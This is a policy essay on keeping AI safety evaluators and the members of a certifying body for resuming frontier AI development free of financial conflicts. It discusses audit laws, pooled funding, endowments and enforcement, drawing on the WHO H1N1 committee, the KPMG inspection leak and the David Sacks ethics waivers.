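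Illinois went furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety plan and the law's other requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment or its size depend on the results. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

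Even with the ban on result-based pay, an auditor may go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. An auditor might earn $3 million a year from a developer and expect to keep the work for five years. It would keep the first year's fee whatever it reported, but a harsh report could cost it the other $12 million. The developer also redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Without the full version, the state would find a lenient audit harder to detect.

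Developers may have few auditors to choose from at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises them to start looking early, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Scarcity could help an auditor resist pressure from a developer, since the developer would struggle to replace it. But an auditor that lost a developer's business would have few other customers.

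*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state may divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers. The arrangement resembles American financial auditing, in that companies fund the regulator through a compulsory charge and pay the auditor under a private contract.

California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply for an official designation if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators, so these evaluators still have to attract customers. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's reputation can hire someone else or nobody. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register but also leaves them working for clients.

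The federal arrangement is voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. Under it, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will pick their auditors before those standards exist. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses self-regulation and could devalue independent evaluation.

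Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give evaluators a role in federal law without requiring them to hold a licence. The Next Web describes the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government therefore could not stop a lenient evaluator from operating by revoking its licence. To block a model, the government would have to prove in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which Kalkar and colleagues say means a threat of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. If the final version overrode the Illinois act, Congress would need to replace that act's ban on result-based pay.

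METR refuses money from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose, but it still relies on them for free access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, at least until it runs out, but rates free credits from a provider lower because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. Twelve projects are a small sample, but the point also applies to a certifying body, which should pay for its evaluators' computing. The law should guarantee those evaluators access to the models.

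### Limits on income from one client

If companies keep paying evaluators directly, it would help to limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one company. Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other fields usually treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the audit firm's yearly fees. They doubt that these figures suit AI, because so few companies build the most advanced systems.

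An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the White House Accord would get 16.7% from each, which is above both limits. If each company paid $1 million, the evaluator would need $667,000 from other sources to meet the 15% limit, or $4 million to meet the 10% limit. Most evaluators work for fewer than six leading developers, so they would need even more outside income.

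Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or evaluators that also serve smaller AI companies or do other kinds of work. But the extra work must not create a new conflict of interest. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the consulting meant that Andersen was checking work it had helped to design.

A limit on income from each client also doesn't account for the interest that clients share in an exit decision. An evaluator that met the 10% limit in the example could still get 60% of its income from six developers, most of which would probably want development to resume. A founding law could add a second limit on total income from organisations that would gain from the same decision. That limit should apply equally to an evaluator that got 60% of its income from six donors who support the ban.

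### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues would end direct payment altogether. In their proposal, money for evaluations would move through a compulsory fund:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay a fee in advance. The fee rises with the amount and complexity of the testing they are likely to need, and a publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits inside the body that licenses evaluators but has its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part.
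3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. They cover planned evaluations, a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs.
4. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan of their tests. An independent committee discards inadequate bids, compares the cost of the rest, and uses rotation or competition to choose among them.
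5. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot pick another.
6. The administrator pays in stages, when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. It does not see the findings, and it pays no more for good news or for a longer list of faults.
7. The licensing body later reviews a sample of the work. An evaluator whose conclusions lack support must redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that keeps making serious mistakes can lose its licence.

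The fund would separate paying for a test from choosing who runs it, as the Gujarat experiment did, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. But Gujarat's auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed price, while Kalkar and colleagues' evaluators would compete for work before a committee. Price competition was part of the problem under Gujarat's old rules. A committee with discretion also gives companies and campaign groups a new target for pressure, although its members would have to disclose conflicts and recuse themselves.

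A certifying body could combine the two designs by setting a fixed price for each kind of test and drawing lots among the evaluators qualified to do it. If 20 evaluations cost $2 million each, having a second team repeat a random fifth of them as a check would add $8 million, and repeating all of them would add $40 million. Both sums are small compared with the tens of billions that companies might gain from a vote to resume.

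Nobody has yet run such a fund for AI, and most of the institutions it needs don't exist. The Gujarat results are the best reason to support the idea, but they cover only two years in one state and mostly one industry.

### Donors who own AI shares

An evaluator that refuses company money usually depends on donors instead, and some of the people who give most to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. AEF-1's equity rule concerns shares that evaluators and their families hold, so an evaluator could comply with it while getting most of its funding from a single investor in an AI company. METR's refusal of gifts from AI company employees would not exclude an outside investor either.

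A donor's shares in AI companies can give evaluators a financial interest in ending the ban, even if the donor never mentions the shares. Suppose a donor has $5 billion, including $4 billion in AI companies, and gives 1% of that wealth, or $50 million, to evaluators each year. If a vote to resume raised the shares by 25%, the donor would have $6 billion and the yearly gift would rise to $60 million. The evaluators would gain $10 million a year from a finding that helped to end the ban.

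The same donor might care about AI risk and prefer to fund people who share that concern, which would push evaluators the other way. Nobody has measured either effect, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger for a particular donor. It would therefore be unfair to assume that all evaluators with such a donor favour the companies, or that they all favour the ban.

Simple rules would reduce both pressures. Evaluators working for the certifying body could name every donor who supplies more than 5% of their income and say whether that donor holds AI shares above a set amount. They could accept large gifts only as a single payment or a fixed series that the donor can't cancel, and sell any donated AI shares immediately. The limit on income from organisations with the same interest should count investors in AI companies as well as the companies themselves. The pooled fund should pay the whole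 cost of the tests that decide the vote, so that no donor supports that work directly.

These rules would be costly for small evaluators, which may have only one or two major donors. Some might have to turn down money before the fund existed to replace it. A founding law could phase in the limits over several years but require full disclosure from the start.

### Budgets that depend on the vote

An exit decision could create or abolish the certifying body's main source of income, a problem most regulators don't have. The FDA, for example, will have more drugs to review whatever it decides about the current one. The table uses invented figures for a body that needs $50 million a year.

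| Source of money | Yearly income after a refusal | Yearly income after approval | Answer it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million licence fees from six developers, due only once development resumes | $0 | $120 million | Resume |
| A levy of 0.05% on AI sales of $100 billion, which double after approval | $50 million | $100 million | Resume |
| A budget that ends with the ban | $50 million | $0 | Keep the ban |
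| A $50 million fee per application, with one application a year until approval | $50 million | $0 | Keep the ban |
| A fixed sum | $50 million | $50 million | Neither |

Application fees could give the body a financial reason to refuse. If a single approval lifts the ban for everyone, no one needs to apply again, whereas a refused company may reapply and pay every year. Fees are roughly neutral for a drug regulator because the company pays whatever the decision, and a successful company soon returns with another product.

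A levy on sales has a less obvious flaw. AI companies would probably sell more once they could build new general systems, so the body would collect more if it let development resume. It should instead fix the total it needs and divide that among the payers, as the US audit board does. During a long ban, though, some payers might close or leave the industry. If three of six equal payers did so, each remaining payer's bill would double from $8.3 million to $16.7 million. Charging chip makers and data-centre owners as well would spread the cost.

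Members wouldn't personally receive any of this money, so a budget probably tempts them less than a shareholding would. It might influence their staff more. If 100 engineers expected to lose their jobs after a vote to resume, they could find reasons for another round of tests without being told to. The outside evaluators also need protection from financial pressure, since mandatory audits after resumption could bring them far more work than a ban would. The pooled fund could pay them a yearly retainer for a fixed period, regardless of the vote.

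### A fund that pays the same either way

The safest design is probably an endowment that a legislature funds before the body starts work. It would pay the body a fixed sum every year until a set date, even if the members voted to let development resume long before then. Members and staff would keep their pay until their terms or contracts ended. After such a vote, they could monitor whether the assumptions behind it still held and publish what they had learned.

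The cost is manageable. To pay an amount A each year for n years, with investments that earn a return r after inflation, the fund needs:

A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

A fund earning 2% a year would need about $642 million at the start to pay out $50 million a year for 15 years. Taxpayers could provide the money, or a one-off levy could collect it from AI companies when the ban began. Six companies paying equal shares would owe about $107 million each. Once the companies had paid, they could not withhold the money, and the fund would not shrink if one of them later went bankrupt.

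The trustees would have to invest carefully to limit how much the endowment gained from a vote to resume. In the broad share fund described earlier, 30% of the money was in companies whose shares would rise 20% after such a vote. An endowment of $642 million in that fund would gain about $39 million. Investing in inflation-linked government bonds instead would avoid most of that gain.

An endowment also has weaknesses. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The money was meant to last six years, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for more. As a fund nears its end, whoever can renew it gains influence over the people it pays. A legislature could weaken that influence by extending the fund by one year every year. If a hostile legislature then voted to stop,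 the body would still have more than a decade of income.

Later politicians could also change the law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request money for a quarter, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Payments to a certifying body should therefore be automatic, so that a hostile chair can't cut off its funding by not requesting it. A legislature could still repeal the fund, but that would at least require a public vote.

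An international body would be more exposed to financial pressure, because states can stop paying. The United States and China together are responsible for about 42% of the United Nations' regular budget, and they would probably be the largest contributors to a body that supervised an AI treaty. Collecting several years' contributions before the treaty took effect would reduce their leverage over the body.

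A fixed sum may also prove too small or too large. Testing could become much more expensive as permitted systems improve, and having to ask for more money would expose the body to political pressure again. If the pooled fund kept paying for tests, with fees that vary with the workload, the endowment would only have to cover salaries and offices, whose costs are easier to predict. If the sum were too large, the law could require the body to return the surplus to the treasury at the end of the period.

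A body with guaranteed funding also has less reason to work well. It might let an application sit for years, and under a ban a delay has the same effect as a refusal. The law could require a yearly outside audit of the body's spending and a decision on each application within, say, 18 months. Members should be able to extend the deadline once, with published reasons, so that they don't approve a system just because time has run out.

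## Who enforces the rules, and how have they failed?

Rules about shares, jobs and funding work only if someone notices when a member breaks them. In three well-documented failures, an organisation had to police itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept the names of its pandemic advisers secret, staff of the US audit regulator leaked inspection plans to a firm where they wanted to work, and the White House cleared its own AI adviser to keep hundreds of technology investments. People who fear a particular decision can also misuse enforcement by filing conflict complaints to remove members or delay a vote. A certifying body needs an outside office that can check members' declarations and rule quickly on complaints.

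### Checking what members declare

Members fill in their own disclosure forms, and many gaps can go unnoticed, as they did in the forms of the US vaccine and health advisers described earlier. An enforcement office should compare each form with records the member does not control, such as tax returns, share registers and company payrolls.

France created an office of this kind in 2013, after its budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, turned out to have a secret foreign bank account. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life checks the declarations of ministers and members of parliament with help from the tax authorities, and a false declaration can lead to three years in prison. The weaker US Office of Government Ethics writes rules and reviews forms but leaves investigations to inspectors general and prosecutions to the Justice Department.

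American drug companies must report their payments to doctors, which let journalists at Science trace money that reached FDA advisers after a vote. No similar law covers AI companies' payments to researchers. The law that creates the body could require AI developers, and groups that campaign for or against the ban, to report every payment, grant and share award they give to its members, alternates and staff. The office could then look for payments that only the payer or only the recipient reported.

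Checking everyone would be cheap. At 40 hours each, 13 members and 13 alternates would take 1,040 hours, about half of one investigator's year.

Thorough checks also allow smaller penalties. Suppose a hidden stake would earn a member an amount G, and the office has a probability *q* of discovering it. If a member who is caught loses the gain and pays a fine F, cheating has a negative expected return only when:

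F > G × (1 − q) / q

To deter a member who stands to gain $1 million from a hidden stake, the fine must exceed $4 million if the office finds one such stake in five, but only $250,000 if it finds four in five. Few members could pay the larger fine, so a law that relied on harsh penalties and rare checks would deter less than it seemed to. Prison sentences for deliberate false statements would help deter members rich enough to ignore a fine.

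The office should publish its rulings and the reasons for them, including when it clears a member, so that outsiders can tell a careful clearance from a favour.

### When a conflict comes to light after the vote

Suppose a 13-member body votes 9 to 4 to let development resume, just reaching its two-thirds threshold, and one of the nine turns out to have hidden shares in a developer. Removing that vote leaves eight, so the ban would stay. But removing a vote cannot reverse a decision to keep the ban. If the body had voted 8 to 5 for resumption and one of the five opponents had hidden the fact that a campaign group paid them a salary, removing that vote would still leave eight in favour, one short of the nine needed.

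Under a fairer rule, an alternate who attended the hearings would cast a replacement vote in either case. This would not undo any influence the member had on colleagues. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court ordered a new hearing because one state judge should have stood aside, even though that judge's vote had not decided the case. A certifying body could hold a full rehearing only when the member had played a leading part, for example by examining the company's safety methods for their colleagues.

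Timing matters more than the choice of remedy, because cancelling a vote does not remove a dangerous system that a company has already built. The founding law could keep the ban for 90 days after a vote to resume while the office checks every member again for conflicts. If a conflict emerged later, new training could stop until a replacement vote.

### The WHO's secret committee

On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared that a new strain of influenza, H1N1, had caused a pandemic. She had consulted an emergency committee of 16 people, of whom the WHO named only the chair, John MacKenzie. The others had declared their interests to the WHO and signed confidentiality agreements that barred them from confirming they were members. The declaration activated dormant government contracts for pandemic vaccines, in which companies had invested around $4 billion.

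A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported a joint investigation by the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its strongest evidence concerned guidance the WHO had published in 2004, which told countries that wanted to use antiviral drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying the guidance's author, Fred Hayden, for lectures and consulting at the time. Hayden said that experts had filled in declaration forms for the 2002 meeting behind the guidance, but the WHO did not publish the forms with the guidance, and Chan's office refused to release them to the journalists.

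The investigation found much less about the emergency committee itself. It confirmed three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaking fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which makes flu drugs and vaccines.

The WHO replied that it had kept the experts' names secret to protect them from commercial and other influences, that it had always intended to release the names when the committee finished, and that a review would see all the records (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010). MacKenzie told that review that no one from the drug industry had approached him, and that companies could not have approached the other experts because nobody knew who they were (Intellectual Property Watch, *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response*).

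Secrecy was probably weaker protection than MacKenzie suggested. The WHO drew the committee from a roster of about 160 experts, and the journalists needed only that list to identify about 15 flu specialists. A drug company could have approached all 15. The secrecy also harmed people outside the committee. David Salisbury chaired a separate WHO vaccine group whose membership was public, and said journalists abused its members over decisions they had not made.

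The WHO released the names in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. One member, Neil Ferguson, told the trade publication Scrip that the committee had never advised on drugs or vaccines, so commercial interests were not relevant (*WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*). He added that members with current interests should have left the room if the committee had discussed particular products. That test is too narrow. The declaration activated the vaccine contracts, so a member with shares in a vaccine maker had a stake in it even if nobody mentioned vaccines. Similarly, members of a certifying body might discuss only test results, but their vote would still move AI developers' share prices.

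The review, led by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, published its final report in 2011 as the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*. It found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised the secrecy about the committee's members and called for more openness about possible conflicts. The reviewers had access to the records, which makes their main finding credible. But Cohen and Carter had counted 13 people from the WHO's expert roster among the review's 29 members, as well as the emergency committee's own chair, so critics had an obvious reason to doubt its independence. The WHO's decision appears to have been honest, but hiding the members' names made that much harder to show.

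### Inspection plans leaked to KPMG

The US audit board inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's work. It keeps the sample secret until it notifies the firm, so that auditors can't improve the chosen files in advance. In its 2013 inspections, the board found faults in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the largest firms. SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what the firm's staff did next:

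1. KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped the board inspect its audits. Before leaving in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the board would inspect that year. Sweet testified that a senior partner at KPMG told him to remember where his paycheck came from.
2. Sweet asked Cynthia Holder, a friend still at the board, for another confidential document. Holder sent it while seeking a job at KPMG, and joined the firm that August.
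3. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, another inspector, failed to win a promotion. Later that month Wada read Holder the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect.
4. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits but could still edit the supporting files. Its staff reviewed and revised the files for seven banks.
5. In early 2017 Wada leaked the next year's list. A KPMG partner grew suspicious after Sweet warned her about an inspection, and the firm's management reported the matter to the board.

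The leak made KPMG's work look much better. In the 2016 inspections, the board did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had been a regular problem. When the board learned of the leak, it replaced those inspections with inspections of KPMG's audits of ten other banks, and found faults with the loan-reserve work in six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but replacing the spoiled inspections was a good remedy. A certifying body should likewise replace any safety test that a company might have seen in advance.

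In its *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*, the board said it had strengthened its safeguards as soon as it learned of the leak and that its new leadership would keep reviewing them. KPMG said it had zero tolerance for such behaviour and that the leak had not affected any audit opinion, according to a copy of its statement published by The Dig. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for the leak and for cheating by staff in training exams.

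The fraud cases against all six people charged eventually failed. Each defendant had pleaded guilty or been convicted of at least one charge, but in 2022 an appeals court decided in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. By March 2024 courts had thrown out four of the convictions and prosecutors had dropped the other two cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison. A founding law should therefore make it a crime in itself to leak the certifying body's test plans or knowingly use leaked ones.

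According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, Wada was also looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the data. A cooling-off period might have prevented the job moves, but it would not have stopped an angry employee from reading out a list over the phone. The body should take staff off a company's file once they look for work there, and record who opens or copies each file. It could also put a different invented test in each employee's copy of the test plan. If a company prepared for one of these tests, investigators would know whose copy it had seen.

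### The White House waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He worked part-time as a special government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally.

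On 5 March 2025 the White House granted Sacks a waiver for his remaining crypto interests, and it later granted another for AI. Both were (b)(1) waivers, which require the interest to be insubstantial. For crypto, officials reasoned that Sacks's remaining stakes in private companies were less than 3.8% of his investments. Measuring stakes as a percentage lets richer officials keep larger ones. For someone with $1 billion of investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, or 760 times the FDA's ceiling for advisers who need waivers.

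Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm had kept more than 400 investments in technology companies tied to AI, although he had sold holdings such as Amazon, Meta and xAI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called Sacks's ethics waivers a sham that lacked objective analysis and compared them to a pardon in advance.

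Others objected that nobody outside the government could check the figures. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Senator Elizabeth Warren, pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. His later public filings did not give the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes or the dates of his sales, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

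A White House spokeswoman replied that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and that his insights were invaluable. Sacks said that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. But in the crypto waiver, officials wrote only that they had consulted that office and that the decision was the White House's. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* noted that the president had dismissed the office's director a month earlier.

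The sales were a sacrifice, and Sacks may have favoured light regulation regardless of what he owned. But the White House both wanted his services and decided whether his investments mattered. Whoever appoints a member of a certifying body should not also be able to grant that member a waiver. The body's founding law could leave an outside reviewer much less room for favouritism by adopting the FDA's dollar ceiling, its search for experts with fewer conflicts and its advance publication of waivers.

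Britain had a similar dispute in September 2026, when Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, after taking a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards for the conflict had lasted five days and that members of parliament wanted to know how the conflict had been cleared.

### Complaints as a weapon

A government that tolerates one person's conflicts of interest can still use another's as a reason for dismissal. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the top job at the US government's AI testing centre within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, cites unnamed sources who told the Washington Post that officials had forced Burns out over past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. If this is right, Burns lost the post over a former job, while Sacks had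 kept hundreds of current investments. The dismissal of the entire US vaccine committee raised the same suspicion that officials were using conflict rules to get the members they wanted.

Outside parties can use complaints too. In 2013 Nye County, Nevada, which supported a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, asked Nuclear Regulatory Commission chair Allison Macfarlane to withdraw from the case. Macfarlane had co-edited a book that raised doubts about the site. She decided the request herself and refused. The refusal may have been correct, but challengers have little reason to trust a refusal made by the person they challenged.

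People who want the ban to continue could file weak complaints to delay the vote. If each complaint took 30 days to resolve and they challenged 13 members one after another, they could delay the vote by 390 days. If they had to file all their complaints at once and the reviewers heard them together, the delay would be 30 days.

The UN's standard arbitration rules, used in international disputes, are a useful model. A party must challenge an arbitrator within 15 days of learning about the appointment or the reason to doubt the arbitrator. If the arbitrator doesn't step down and the other side doesn't agree to the challenge, an outside authority can decide it. A certifying body could publish members' interests two months before its hearings, accept complaints for three weeks and require a ruling within another 30 days. Later complaints should succeed only if they rest on facts that the complainant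 could not reasonably have found earlier. Members should normally keep working until the ruling, because otherwise an accusation alone would be enough to remove them.

The reviewers should not have appointed the member or be able to choose the replacement. Someone who appointed a member may want to defend the choice, and a new government may want an excuse to replace its predecessor's appointee. A panel of judges drawn by lot would avoid both problems. In the United States, it would also be safer than an executive-branch office, whose head the president could probably dismiss.

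Alternates keep a successful complaint from leaving a seat empty, but they also give people a new motive to complain. If everyone knows that the next alternate favours resumption, supporters of resumption have a reason to challenge a member who opposes it. Officials should therefore wait until after the ruling and then draw the replacement by lot from the alternates in the same speciality, even though a fixed order would be simpler.

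Fines for false complaints could discourage abuse, but they should apply only to people who knew their claims were false. The KPMG leak came to light because a partner reported a suspicion before anyone had proof.

### Publishing interests without exposing members

Members of a certifying body could face threats from people who feared that AI development would resume, or that it wouldn't, and foreign governments might try to bribe or blackmail them. A complete public file on each member would make all of this easier. An intelligence service could use a list of debts, for instance, to find out which members needed money.

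Salisbury, the vaccine adviser, thought secrecy about the source of advice was justified if disclosure might put people at risk, as in discussions of bioterrorism, but not for pandemic influenza. A decision on whether AI development may resume could well carry such risks. But hiding panel members' names would protect them least from the most capable adversaries. A foreign intelligence service or a large AI company could probably identify them, while journalists and ordinary citizens could not.

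The safer course is to publish members' interests but withhold details that would help someone find or blackmail them. The United States moved toward this approach for federal judges after a gunman killed the son of Judge Esther Salas at the family's home in 2020. Two laws passed in 2022 put judges' financial disclosures online and helped judges keep home addresses and other personal details off the internet. A certifying body could likewise publish members' names, jobs, shares and grants, and their spouses' employers but not their spouses' names. Members would report their debts, addresses, relatives abroad and any approach from a foreign government only to the enforcement office. The names of staff who test a particular company could stay confidential until the vote, since the company has more reason to court them and the public has less need to know who they are.

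A secret ballot would give members further protection, because nobody who had threatened or bribed them could confirm how they voted. But it would prevent the public from comparing members' votes with their interests, and the office could not replace a tainted vote without knowing what it was. The body could keep a sealed record of how each member voted and publish it after a fixed period, or earlier if a court found that a member had hidden a conflict. The founding law should allow secret ballots only when there is a credible threat, and a court, not the members, should decide whether there is one.
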